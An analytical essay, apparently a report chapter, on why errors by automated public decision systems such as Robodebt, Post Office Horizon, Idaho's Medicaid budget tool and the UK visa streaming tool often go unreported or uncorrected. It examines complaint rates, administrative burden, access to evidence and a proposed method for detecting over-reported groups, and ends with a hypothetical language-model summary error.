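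Osamor later obtained figures showing that the department had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221, or about 4%. The rate could be low because many honest claimants failed to produce the documents or gave up, but officials could read it as a sign that nearly all the suspensions were right.

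## How errors fail to become complaints

Few complaints about an automated decision system may mean that it makes few errors, or that few of the people it wrongs manage to object. The 4% reinstatement rate for suspended benefit claims is ambiguous in the same way. If complaining effectively takes resources, as the second premise of the argument about political voice holds, overseers will hear least from people without those resources, however many errors those people suffer.

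### Naming, blaming, claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) splits the path from a harm to a dispute into three steps. In naming, people realise that an experience has harmed them. In blaming, they hold someone responsible and believe that something could be done about it. In claiming, they tell whoever is responsible and ask for a remedy. A dispute begins when the other side refuses, or delays so long that the claimant takes it for a refusal.

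In their example, shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. They named the harm when they came to see this as a problem, blamed someone when they held their employer or the manufacturer responsible, and claimed when they asked for compensation.

Only a small fraction of harmful experiences become disputes. Most of the others end early, before any institution has a record of them, because people don't notice the harm, don't blame anyone for it, or complain to a spouse instead of the office responsible.

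Automated decisions make the early steps toward a complaint harder. Refused visa applicants know the outcome but never see the grade the system gave them, so they may well blame their own bank statements. Someone whose benefit advance arrives a day late because a model flagged the request has almost nothing to name as a harm. People with a Robodebt letter were better placed, since a demand for thousands of dollars is hard to overlook, but they had to suspect that a government computer had miscalculated the debt before they could blame it.

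Researchers cannot easily measure these early losses. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, point out that surveys cannot record harms that nobody perceived. Felstiner and colleagues warn that asking people about their symptoms also makes them more likely to notice symptoms. Researchers therefore need a count of the people harmed that does not depend on asking them.

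The tribunal had made only about one first-tier decision on averaging for every 700 people who eventually got Robodebt refunds. The share who complained in some form was certainly higher, because many others complained to Centrelink or a newspaper but never reached a tribunal.

### What it costs to complain

The American public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term "administrative burden" for the costs of dealing with the state. Learning costs come from finding out that a right exists and what the rules are. Compliance costs include forms, evidence, fees and time on hold. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of having no control. Herd and Moynihan argue that governments often impose these burdens on purpose, to make policy without announcing it. Robodebt's designers moved a compliance cost from staff, who used to get wage records from employers,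 to claimants, who had to find old payslips.

Complaining has its own burdens. British claimants who think an official got their disability benefit wrong must first ask the department to reconsider, and may appeal to a tribunal only after that. According to IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, benefit appeals took 35 weeks on average in early 2026, up from 18 at the start of 2013. (Refused visa applicants wait about as long for an administrative review.)

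Benefit appeals are free, but the immigration tribunal charges a fee. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows that between April and June 2026 that tribunal closed about 17,000 appeals and struck out 17% of them, or roughly 2,900, because the fee was unpaid, up from 9% a year earlier. Judges allowed 38% of the appeals they decided. Some people who didn't pay had probably given up on weak cases, so we can't assume that 38% of them would have won. If just a tenth of them would have won, the fee left about 290 wrong decisions standing in three months.

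Psychological burdens are harder to measure. In a 1988 book, Kristin Bumiller argued that coming forward victimises people who have faced discrimination a second time, so many stay quiet. Kritzer, Vidmar and Bogart (1991), in *To Confront or Not to Confront*, list some reasons why victims might stay quiet, including lawyers who won't take cases that are hard to win and employers who are sure they did nothing wrong and fight back.

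Evidence from American food assistance suggests that burdensome procedures filter out people with good claims, although economists have argued that such procedures can be useful because people with weak claims won't bother to go through them. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which claimants whose renewal interviews fell later, leaving less time to reschedule, were less likely to keep their benefits, even when they were eligible. In a field experiment in Los Angeles, letting applicants phone for an interview when it suited them raised approvals by 6%.

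### How many benefit claimants appeal

Britain publishes unusually good figures on Personal Independence Payment, a benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability. Human officials make these decisions after an assessment, so the figures don't measure software errors. They do show how often people with limited means complain when naming a problem is easy, since everyone receives a decision they can read. Officials made 3.6 million initial decisions after assessments between 2021 and 2025, and awarded the benefit in 54% of them. This table follows 1,000 typical decisions, using percentages from DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026).

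| What happened | Number, out of 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| The claimant asked the department to reconsider | 200 |
| The department then changed the award | about 32 |
| The claimant lodged an appeal | about 70 |
| The department gave way before the hearing | about 13 |
| The tribunal overturned the decision | about 30 |

A minister and a campaigner can both truthfully describe the same decisions, one saying that tribunals overturned only 3% of them and the other that tribunals overturned 65% of those they heard. Neither figure is the error rate. The 3% leaves out errors in cases that never reached a hearing, and the 65% covers the people most determined to get one, who probably had stronger cases than average. A tribunal may also hear evidence that the first official never had, so an overturned decision doesn't necessarily mean the official did anything wrong.

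The gaps between the rows are more informative. Of every 1,000 people, officials refused about 460, and 200 asked for reconsideration. Even if all 200 had been refused outright, more than half of the people refused never asked. Roughly 100 of the 200 neither got a change nor appealed. If one in five of them would have won on appeal, which is a guess well below the success rate of those who did appeal, there were 20 uncorrected errors per 1,000 decisions, affecting 72,000 people over five years.

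When claimants appeal after a review of an existing award, officials concede before the hearing in 45% of cases. This helps those claimants, but as with Robodebt, a department that concedes early avoids a ruling on whatever it did wrong.

### Missouri's phone lines

Some people drop out without ever getting a decision on the merits. Daw and colleagues studied the call centres that handle food assistance in Missouri, using data disclosed in the lawsuit Holmes v. Knodell. Applicants had to complete an interview within 30 days, and the state sent them a letter telling them to phone rather than scheduling a time. This was much like the Los Angeles experiment, but in Missouri hardly anyone could get through.

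On average, 54.5% of calls to the state's food assistance call centres ended without an answer. At one of the busier centres, callers who reached a person typically waited about two hours, and some callers to such lines pay by the minute. One plaintiff rang ten times in three days. Nearly half of the state's denials were for not completing a required step such as the interview, whether or not the applicant qualified for food assistance.

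The agency records these cases as an applicant's failure to call rather than an official's mistake. Routine federal oversight didn't help much either, because reviewers take random samples of case files mainly to check whether states paid the right amount, and a family that never got through received no payment to check. It took a court to rule that the call centre itself had violated due process, the constitutional requirement that the state give people a fair chance to be heard before depriving them of something.

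Daw and colleagues also found a fault in the standard formula agencies use to staff call centres. It treats callers who hang up as gone for good, so hang-ups shorten the queue, but people who need food call back. At one centre that took about 2,930 calls a day, the researchers estimate that only about 620 came from people newly seeking benefits. Most of the rest came from people trying again or renewing. The centre had 52 staff. Bringing the average wait below a minute would take 125 under the standard formula and 194 under a model that includes repeat calls. Overseers make a similar mistake when they assume that people who don't complain are satisfied.

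### Fewer errors or fewer reports

The number of reports an overseer receives is a product of three things:

reports = decisions × error rate × reporting rate

Take two groups of people subject to the same system. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 10% |
| Errors | 200 | 1,000 |
| Reporting rate | 40% | 4% |
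| Reports | 80 | 40 |
| Errors nobody reports | 120 | 960 |

Group B suffers five times as many errors as group A but files half as many reports. An overseer who opens an inquiry after 50 reports will investigate the treatment of group A after about 125 errors, but group B's 1,000 errors will not trigger an inquiry.

Small differences between groups can compound into reporting rates as far apart as 4% and 40%. Suppose an error becomes a recorded complaint only if the person notices it, blames the agency, finds out how to complain, completes the complaint and persists until someone records it. If 80% of people get through each stage, the reporting rate is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If 50% do, it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The first group's reporting rate is about ten times as high, although its members are only 1.6 times as likely to get through each stage.

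The same calculation applies to a worry Felstiner and colleagues had about reforms such as free legal help and small claims courts, which mostly help at the last stage and do nothing for people who dropped out earlier. Suppose a reform gets everyone who reaches the fifth stage through it. Per 1,000 errors, complaints rise from 328 to 410 in the better-placed group and from 31 to 63 in the worse-placed group. The gap between the groups widens, but the ratio narrows from about ten to one to under seven to one. Whether the reform increases inequality depends on whether the gap or the ratio matters. If an overseer waits for a fixed number of complaints before acting, the worse-placed group may have gained more.

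A rise in complaints is ambiguous too. Claimants lodged 46,000 benefit appeals between April and June 2026, up 55% on a year earlier (*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*). Officials may be making more errors, but the IFS says growth in the underlying applications is a significant reason for the rise in tribunal appeals generally. DWP had also just cleared 42% more reconsiderations than in the same quarter a year earlier, which allowed more people to appeal.

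To tell whether few reports mean few errors, we need evidence other than the reporting rate. Researchers who study city services face the same problem, because a neighbourhood with few reports of fallen trees or broken street lights may have few problems or few people who report them. In a 2024 article, Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg used duplicate reports. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the city knows that it exists, so the speed at which further reports of the same tree arrive shows how readily people in that area report things. They found substantial differences between neighbourhoods in New York and Chicago, which correlated with social and economic conditions. Gabriel Agostini, Emma Pierson and Garg instead used the fact that floods tend to hit adjacent areas together, so a block with no reports that is surrounded by flooded ones has probably flooded too.

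Duplicate reports won't help with automated decisions, because a wrong debt notice reaches only one person, while a whole street can see a fallen tree. The flooding approach is more promising because a faulty rule affects similar people in similar ways. One casual worker's false debt is good evidence that other casual workers have false debts too, but only someone with access to the files can identify them.

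### Finding a harmed group among the reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a way for the administrator of a public reporting system to spot groups that a system harms more than others. It is meant for people who don't know whether their bad experience is part of a pattern, like the Romanian care worker in Leicester. It works as follows:

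1. For each group, such as women over 65, find its share of everyone the system makes decisions about.
2. As reports arrive, keep track of the group's share of the reports.
3. Raise an alarm when its share of reports exceeds its share of the population by more than a chosen factor, β, and by more than chance would explain.

The administrator checks many groups after every report, which creates many opportunities for a false alarm, so the method sets a stricter threshold when there are more groups. In one version, the administrator in effect makes a series of bets that a group is over-represented, starting with an imaginary $1. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the method flags the group when the stake reaches $290. If the group isn't over-represented, the stake is very unlikely to grow that large, however long the betting continues.

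An alarm shows only that a group files many reports for its size. To conclude that the group also suffers more harm, the administrator must assume that its members file at most b times as many reports per harmful event as the average person. If the group's share of reports is β times its share of the population, its risk of harm is then at least β/b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

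#### Vaccines and mortgages

The first test used real reports to the American government about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid vaccination. With β at 2, the betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Researchers confirmed the pattern only later, in studies with more data. Dai and colleagues knew in advance which side effect to look for, although early case studies might have pointed an administrator towards it at the time. Manufacturers and health professionals also have to report to this database, so it doesn't rely on patients to name and blame for themselves. Benefit claimants have no equivalent of a doctor to recognise that a debt is wrong.

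The second test concerned American mortgage lending in 2019, in which journalists had already found racial disparities. No reporting system existed, so the researchers simulated one, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They tried three assumptions about who complains: everyone refused a loan, mostly people with healthy finances, or mostly people with poor finances. With β at 1.2, the betting version raised an alarm after about 400 to 640 reports on average, and the groups it flagged first had about 1.7 times the average risk of being refused despite healthy finances. With β at 1.8, it needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports. In the simulation where people with healthy finances complained most, a more cautious version processed 40,000 reports without raising an alarm in any of 100 trials.

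The chance of complaining did not depend directly on race, sex or age in any of the three simulations. The researchers therefore didn't test the case that matters most here, in which members of the harmed group complain less because of who they are.

#### A quiet group

Groups A and B in the table each make up half of the population, but A files 80 of the 120 reports, or 67%, which is 1.33 times its share of the population. With enough reports and a low β, the method would flag group A, even though A suffers a fifth as many errors as group B. An administrator who assumed that no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average would conclude that A's risk was above average. In fact A reports four times as readily as average (0.4 reports per error against 0.1 overall), so its risk is 1.33 divided by 4, or a third of the average. The formula is correct, but the administrator has to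 know the reporting rates, which can't be worked out from the reports alone.

So the guarantee protects against false alarms from groups that complain readily, and offers nothing to a group that complains too little. Other limits also bear hardest on marginal groups:

- If two groups suffer equally, the method finds the larger one sooner.
- The administrator must know each group's share of the population. The vaccine database didn't record race, so the researchers couldn't look for racial differences. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has a similar gap for people who ask for advances.
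- The method finds differences between groups. It would have detected Robodebt's harm to casual workers only if someone had thought to record who was a casual worker.

### When poor people complain a great deal

Poor people do complain, sometimes in large numbers, which is a problem for the second premise. Disability claimants asked for 710,000 reconsiderations of decisions made in those five years. Consumer surveys don't show that poor people are unusually passive either. *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1981) lists earlier studies in which 40% of low-income New Yorkers with a faulty purchase or similar problem had complained, compared with 33% of consumers across 34 American cities and 72% in a national sample. The studies defined complaints differently, so the safest conclusion is that complaint rates vary a lot.

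People complain about discrimination more often than survey results first suggested. Miller and Sarat found that only 29% of Americans who said they had experienced it made a claim, compared with 80% to 95% for other problems such as debts and disputes with landlords. Kritzer and colleagues reanalyzed the same survey and found that much of the gap came from how claims were defined. Consumers counted as claiming if they had complained at all, but victims of discrimination counted only if they had gone to a government agency or asked for something specific. Counting every complaint raised the victims' rate to 57%, and to 63% for discrimination at work. For some types of discrimination, people complained at least as often as they did about other problems.

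This weakens the claim that marginal people rarely speak up, but only for harms they have already recognized. The surveys asked people who believed that someone had discriminated against them. A foreigner whom a model flagged for an extra check, and who thinks the questions are routine, would not be counted in the 57% or in the group it was calculated from. The difference in definitions also matters for overseers, because someone who phones a helpline to say that a decision is unfair, without asking for anything in particular, has complained under only one of them.

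The premise holds better for some systems than for others. Many people with little money will complain when they learn of the harm by letter, the tribunal is free and the sum matters, but they struggle to get the system itself corrected. Most people will never complain if the harm is a delay or an unexplained interview.

Some complaints are mistaken, and this can make complaints from quiet groups seem less credible. Suppose 1% of the people whom the system treats correctly complain anyway. In the illustrative table, group A then files 98 mistaken complaints along with its 80 sound ones, and group B files 90 along with its 40. An official who carefully checks every complaint will find that 45% of A's are justified and only 31% of B's. The official would then have statistical grounds for taking B's complaints less seriously, even though the system makes errors about B's members five times as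 often.

People can also organise complaints for their own purposes. A campaign might ask supporters to send in hundreds of similar reports in a week, and a statistical test that treats each report as independent would count one decision to organise as hundreds of separate experiences. That is a reason to check the cases behind the reports, not to discount them. But without organisation of some kind, people who complain one at a time may never find out that they have the same problem, whereas the constituents who all went to Kate Osamor's office did.

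## Whether lack of voice explains weak scrutiny

The people least able to complain may wait longest for officials to fix a faulty system, but their lack of voice isn't necessarily the cause. False welfare debts and visa refusals also reach people one at a time, and the agency holds all the records and often gains from its own mistakes. If those features explain the delay, well-connected people in the same position would wait just as long.

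### Forty-three contested systems

Pi and colleagues recorded how long each of their 43 disputes lasted. Their keyword search of the AI Incident Database returned 296 results. They added two academic collections, of 40 and 48 cases, and some disputes from the news. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates to screen. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer introduced new kinds of challenger, tactic or outcome. This method is good for finding the range of tactics officials use, but it can't show how common each one is.

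They found six tactics that companies and officials use against challengers:

- They deny responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a fare, was "a separate legal entity".
- They deny the harm or play it down. When new software in Arkansas cut home-care hours for nearly half of the people receiving care, officials pointed to those whose hours had gone up.
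- They restrict who can bring a challenge, and where. Arkansas said that claimants had to finish the agency's own appeals before going to court.
- They defend the algorithm. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the A-level grading system "robust" and "dependable".
- They keep it secret. Idaho and the Houston school district both said that their formulas were trade secrets.
- They concede a little, or concede late. Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the software.

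Officials also use these tactics against people with political voice. In Houston, the school district used software to rate unionised teachers, who sued. Like the disabled adults who sued Idaho, the teachers faced a trade secrecy claim and got round it by arguing that they had no fair chance to contest their results. The teachers settled in three years, whereas the Idaho case has run for 14. Both groups had a strong organisation behind them, so the difference probably comes from what each asked for. Houston only had to stop firing teachers based on scores they couldn't challenge, but Idaho still had to set each person's care budget somehow.

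Pi and colleagues explain such differences with five factors: how tangible the harm is and how clearly people can trace it to someone, how broad and visible the coalition is, what the institution would lose by giving way, whether anyone can enforce a ruling, and how the challengers frame their case. Political voice matters mainly through the coalition. On their account, a strong coalition can't make up for the lack of an enforceable rule, and enforcement matters most after the challengers have won. They derived the factors from the same 43 cases they use them to explain, and nobody has yet tested the factors on new cases.

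A rough comparison of how long the disputes lasted favours the claim about voice. Seven cases concern systems that rationed care or welfare, or profiled vulnerable families, in Arkansas, Idaho, Missouri, Jordan, the Netherlands, Argentina and New Zealand. Those disputes lasted between two years and more than 14, with a median of at least seven. Four others concern systems that ranked doctors, teachers, students and surgical patients, and none lasted more than three years. But the two groups also differ in how the harm occurred, what the alternatives cost and how much money was at stake. The durations are also imprecise. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments counts as a dispute of under a year, though it achieved little or nothing.

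### Six systems side by side

The table below adds the Post Office's Horizon software to five systems already discussed. "First serious warning" means the first time someone in a position to know told those in charge what was wrong.

| System | People affected | First serious warning | End | Time between | Did harm strike everyone at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grading algorithm | School-leavers | July 2020, from a committee of MPs | Withdrawn August 2020 | About five weeks | Yes, on results day |
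| Visa streaming tool | Foreign applicants | 2017, from the Chief Inspector | Withdrawn August 2020 | Three years | No |
| Robodebt | Current and former welfare recipients | Late 2014, from government lawyers | Averaging ended November 2019 | Five years | No, but thousands of letters went out each week |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, many with foreign backgrounds | Spring 2017, from a tax office lawyer | All-or-nothing repayment rule ended October 2019 | Two and a half years | No |
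| Idaho's Medicaid budget tool | Disabled adults | January 2012, in a lawsuit | No replacement by early 2026, though a court stopped the cuts | 14 years so far | No, budgets came up for review each year |
| Horizon | Subpostmasters | About 2000, from subpostmasters disputing shortfalls | Prosecutions ended 2015, and a court found the software faulty in 2019 | 15 to 19 years | No |

Political voice alone does not explain the waits in the table. If it did, foreign visa applicants would have waited longest for scrutiny, and subpostmasters would have had one of the shortest waits.

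### Horizon

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices, often alongside a shop. From 1999 the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in their branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster make up the shortfall, and it brought its own prosecutions for theft and false accounting. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that it wrongfully prosecuted about 1,000 people. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) notes that some people had to repay small sums while others went to prison. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

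Subpostmasters could vote, owned businesses and were often well known in their villages. Schneider and Ingram's table puts business among the advantaged groups, which policy is supposed to treat generously. Yet senior people at the Post Office knew that the early version of Horizon could make mistakes, and Payne (2025) quotes the inquiry's conclusion that they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chairman, has since admitted in its *We apologise unreservedly* that it did not listen to postmasters.

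Subpostmasters lost their standing once the Post Office accused them of theft, so a defender of the claim about voice could argue that they lacked voice too. But if everyone whom officials disbelieve counts as lacking voice, no case could count against the claim. Before the accusations, subpostmasters had far more voice than people on welfare. They even had a representative body, the National Federation of SubPostmasters, though it depended on the Post Office for money and defended Horizon.

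The strength of the Post Office counterexample depends on what counts as the first serious warning. Most early complaints were private disputes about one branch's accounts. The trade magazine Computer Weekly first reported several of them together in 2009, and the prosecutions ended six years later. Even if the delay is counted from 2009, people with votes, businesses and sympathetic MPs waited about as long as the welfare claimants affected by Robodebt, so lack of voice can't be necessary for a long delay.

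Voice may still have helped the subpostmasters later. A television drama made them national heroes in January 2024, and by the end of May Parliament had passed a law quashing hundreds of their convictions. Parliament probably would not have done the same for people convicted of benefit fraud.

### Harm that arrives all at once

When a system harms many people on the same day, they can find each other, realize the mistake wasn't theirs and get a week of press coverage. A-level students did this in August 2020, when an algorithm marked down nearly 40% of grades. It hit state schools hardest, and the government reversed the downgrades within days. That December, trainee doctors at Stanford's hospital protested after an algorithm left frontline staff out of the first round of Covid vaccines, and the hospital dropped the algorithm within days.

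These two groups also had plenty of political voice. To separate voice from timing, we need people with little voice who suffered a sudden shared harm. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) includes one possible case among 168 legal disputes over algorithms. California locked large numbers of unemployed people out of their benefits on suspicion of fraud, then reversed this after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

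| | Harm all at once | Harm one person at a time |
|---|---|---|
| More voice | A-level grades: days | Horizon: 15 to 19 years |
| Less voice | California lockouts: Stewart dates the case to 2021 | Robodebt: five years |

The columns differ much more than the rows do. Four hand-picked cases can't prove anything, and unemployed Californians during a pandemic were numerous enough to worry legislators. But the pattern suggests that scrutiny depends more on how harm occurs than on who suffers it.

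Sudden, shared harm seems to explain how a fault gets into the news better than it explains whether officials then give way. In Arkansas, nearly half of home-care recipients lost hours in 2016, and they were still in litigation in 2023. Some of them needed help to get out of bed, which makes it hard to protest outside a government office. Robodebt had harmed enough people at once to become a national scandal by January 2017, but it ran for almost three more years.

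### A cheap alternative

Officials can easily drop a system if they have an alternative ready. Pi and colleagues single out four disputes that ended within a year, and every institution involved had an easy alternative. Teachers had already predicted the A-level grades, and Stanford could let people decide who got vaccines. The other two disputes involved chatbots that their owners could switch off, one that gave harmful advice to people with eating disorders and one in South Korea that produced hate speech.

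Medicaid, the American public health scheme for people with low incomes, pays for the care of adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. Idaho cut these adults' care budgets using a new formula and refused to say how it worked. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* describes the lawsuit that the civil liberties group filed in January 2012. The group won an order that stopped the cuts and made the state publish its formulas, and an appeal court upheld the order in 2015. In March 2016 the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated due process.

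The state agreed to build a replacement, aiming to finish within two years. It missed that goal and then the judge's deadline of June 2022. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) explains why. Idaho had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic, and federal officials told the state it would have to run the old and new assessments side by side while that funding lasted. The department decided to wait, without asking the judge for more time or looking for money to run both.

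The second problem was again secrecy. The new assessment belonged to a professional association that wouldn't let claimants see the user's manual. The plaintiffs asked the court to order its disclosure and won in 2023. The association then refused to work with Idaho, and the state had to start looking for another assessment. The plaintiffs blamed the department for choosing a secret tool, but their lawyers had sat on the working group that compared the options, and apparently nobody had foreseen the problem.

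Winmill held the department in contempt in March 2025, but called it "a close call" because officials had made serious efforts. He ordered the department to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for a year of monitoring the settlement. After more than 13 years on the case, he added that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising agreements like this one. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) says the department has had to go "back to square one".

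Disabled people in Idaho have not suffered the same harm throughout the past 14 years. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011 until a new system is ready. They therefore got an individual remedy fairly early but are still waiting for the system to be fixed. Pi and colleagues record the case as ongoing, while Stewart records it as won. The delay has begun to harm them in another way, though. In 2026 legislators cut the pay of the firms that provide their care by $21.8 million. News From The States reports that some legislators said part of an earlier pay rise had been meant for the new budget tool, which never arrived.

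Lack of an alternative explains the Idaho case better than lack of voice does. It also explains why the Post Office kept Horizon, since every branch needed some way to keep accounts. But it doesn't explain the prosecutions, which the Post Office could have stopped at no cost, or the visa tool. When the Home Office withdrew that tool, staff sorted applications by hand with four simple checks, and they could have done the same in 2017. Officials can give way quickly when they have an easy alternative, but somebody usually has to push them to do it.

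### Who gets to see the evidence

Stewart argues that challengers win if they can get the evidence. The 168 disputes cover seven areas, from hiring to policing, between 2012 and 2025. Stewart coded challengers as having full access if they got the system's inputs and outputs plus either its logic or comparable cases, and partial access if they got outputs or could infer patterns from them. Of the disputes that had ended, challengers with some access won 101 of 109, and those without won one of 11. Most of the failures with access were claims against online platforms, which American law largely shields from liability.

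Thirty of the disputes concern government benefits and similar public systems, including the A-level algorithm, the visa tool, Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits, Idaho and Horizon. Challengers succeeded in all 20 finished cases where they had access to the evidence, and in one of the three where they did not. That one was in California, where they succeeded through political pressure. Explanations did not make up for a lack of evidence. Across all 168 disputes, four challengers received detailed reasons for the decision but had no way to check them, and all four lost.

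These figures are weaker evidence than they look. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were vague. People with specific claims tend to win anyway, so this coding creates part of the link between access and winning. Timing is also a problem, because Stewart codes Robodebt as a full-access case even though the most damaging documents came out in 2022 and 2023, after the government had stopped averaging in 2019. Stewart acknowledges the limits of the data and says that strong cases may both obtain evidence and win, without one causing the other.

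The Horizon case suggests that access to evidence still mattered a great deal. For most of the period, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless the defence produced evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Hundreds of subpostmasters pleaded guilty or lost at trial before 555 subpostmasters sued together and obtained the records of Horizon's bugs. Stewart's database includes two rulings from that group action, both coded as wins with full access. It omits the hundreds of earlier defeats without access, which would have strengthened the link between access and winning.

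Political voice helps people get access to evidence, so the two aren't really rival explanations. In Stewart's finished cases, government agencies always had access, and public-interest groups, unions and academics had it 93% of the time, compared with 72% for people with private lawyers or no lawyer. The contrast is sharper in Indiana, where the state hired IBM to automate its welfare offices, leading to mass wrongful denials. Stewart lists a 2012 challenge by claimants that failed without access to evidence, and a case in which the state, with full access, recovered $78 million from IBM.

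Stewart proposes that anyone who receives an adverse decision should be able to resubmit edited details up to 50 times to see whether the result changes. A 58-year-old woman rejected by hiring software could make her graduation date 20 years later and compare her scores. This would help people who already know that a system has rejected them, but it would do little for the care worker in Leicester, whose advance arrived a day late, so there is no adverse decision to test. For fraud detection, Stewart would give access only to licensed representatives, to stop fraudsters learning the system, so benefit claimants would again need someone to act for them.

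### Money

Officials have a reason to defend a system whose mistakes bring in or save money. Robodebt's budget depended on income averaging, the Dutch tax office reclaimed entire allowances, Idaho's formula cut spending, and subpostmasters paid for shortfalls that Horizon had wrongly reported. Those disputes lasted between two and a half years and nearly two decades. The A-level algorithm saved no money, and officials dropped it within days of students getting their results. If this explanation is right, governments would treat rich people the same way if a software error billed them.

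Savings explain Horizon better than lack of political voice does. But savings can't be the whole explanation, because the visa tool lasted three years after the inspectors' warning, and a wrongful refusal earns the Home Office nothing beyond the fee it would have collected anyway. Savings also eventually stop mattering. By late 2019 Robodebt had recovered little more than it cost, and officials were mostly protecting themselves.

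Money and voice are also hard to separate because politicians choose where to look for savings, as the IRS's audits of low-paid workers suggest. Officials may keep a faulty system to meet a savings target, and they may have set that target there because the people affected have little political voice. Testing this would require a system that raised false debts against wealthy people and that the government was counting on for revenue, and none of the 43 cases involves one.

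### How much attention welfare systems get

The premise that automated decisions about people with little political voice get less scrutiny could be wrong. Automated welfare systems may be among the most closely examined software in government. Public benefits and similar systems make up 30 of Stewart's 168 disputes, behind only employment and criminal justice. Robodebt led to a royal commission, and a Dutch government resigned over childcare benefits. It is hard to think of a tax calculation or a business licence that has had similar attention.

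Some of that attention came in time. Missouri published a new formula for deciding who qualified for Medicaid care before putting it into use. Legal aid groups reviewed the formula, an audit confirmed systemic errors, and the state delayed the change. Pi and colleagues report that fewer people have lost coverage than first projected. The people affected were poor and disabled, and the groups representing them caught the problem before it reached most of them.

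This objection is partly right. Some welfare systems do get examined, but the royal commission and the Dutch inquiry came after years of harm. The number of lawsuits also has to be compared with the number of systems in use. If governments use most of their automated systems on people who claim benefits, 30 disputes could be a small number.

Foreign applicants, who have the least voice, hardly appear in either collection, which supports the claim about voice more directly. Welfare recipients are mostly citizens, and they have legal aid lawyers and lobby groups who know the system. Foreign applicants have less of this support. None of Pi and colleagues' 43 cases concerns visas or asylum, and Stewart's 168 seem to include only two about immigration, the British visa tool and a request for records about American enforcement software. The gap may have other causes, such as official secrecy about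 borders.

### Cases that never become public

Both studies include only disputes that somebody managed to start, which can reverse the result. Suppose 100 systems have a serious fault. Fifty affect people with political voice and fifty affect people without it, and in each group the harm is extreme in 25 systems and moderate in 25. A fault becomes public if the people affected have a voice or if the harm is extreme. Officials then take one year to fix extreme harm and three years to fix moderate harm, whoever the victims are.

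| | Faults | Public | Average time to fix, public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with voice | 50 | 50 | 2 years |
| People without voice | 50 | 25 | 1 year |

In this example, people without a voice get help for only half of the faults, and only because those faults did extreme harm. The other 25 systems keep running. A researcher who studies only the 75 public cases will miss them and conclude that people without a voice get help twice as fast. Real cases are messier, but the same thing probably happens to some extent. When a scandal about poor people reaches a database, it is usually because of something unusual, such as a death, a determined lawyer or a leaked document.

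Stewart points out that lawyers add to the problem by turning down cases they can't prove. Stewart's success rates also add to it because they count only finished disputes, which excludes 17 of the 28 disputes without access to evidence and 31 of the 140 with access. This leaves out the people who have waited longest. An average length of finished disputes would leave out Idaho for the same reason.

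### A study that could settle it

A better study would pick systems at random from a government's full inventory and have auditors recheck a sample of old decisions from each to find faults that nobody had reported. For each faulty system, researchers would need to know when the errors began and stopped, how much political voice the affected people had before the errors began, and when someone first credibly warned a person who could fix the fault.

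Researchers would then compare systems that were alike in how harm occurred, what an alternative would cost, whether errors saved money and how easily people could get the evidence. They would include unfinished cases, treating each delay as at least as long as the time elapsed so far.

People with little political voice might wait longer for anyone to notice a fault, or longer for officials to correct it once they know. Lawyers warned about Robodebt before the scheme started, so all of its delay came after officials knew. Measuring only the time from the first warning to the correction would miss people whose problem nobody ever raised, so the audits are necessary.

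No government seems to publish an inventory good enough for this comparison, and auditors would need access to files that agencies guard closely. Political voice also helps people get evidence, so controlling for access to evidence would hide part of the effect that researchers are looking for. They should report the comparison both with and without that control.

A smaller study could use a system that many governments share. The ACLU of Idaho (2023) says that 20 states and the District of Columbia used the assessment whose manual Idaho's claimants fought to see. The lawyers and disability groups differ from place to place, so researchers could compare when claimants in each first asked for the manual, whether they got it, and how long that took.

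## Whose reports reach AI regulators, incident databases and developers

Until someone does a study like that, overseers depend heavily on whatever reports reach them. Several reporting channels are newer than Robodebt. The European Union has a complaints procedure for AI, volunteers and international organisations run public databases of AI incidents, and developers put rating buttons in their products.

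In a hypothetical case, a benefits office in an EU country buys a language model to summarise disability claims. A former cleaner applies, and her file includes a hospital letter saying she cannot stand for more than ten minutes. The summary leaves this out. The caseworker has a long queue, reads only the summary and refuses the claim. The refusal letter says the medical evidence is insufficient and doesn't mention the model.

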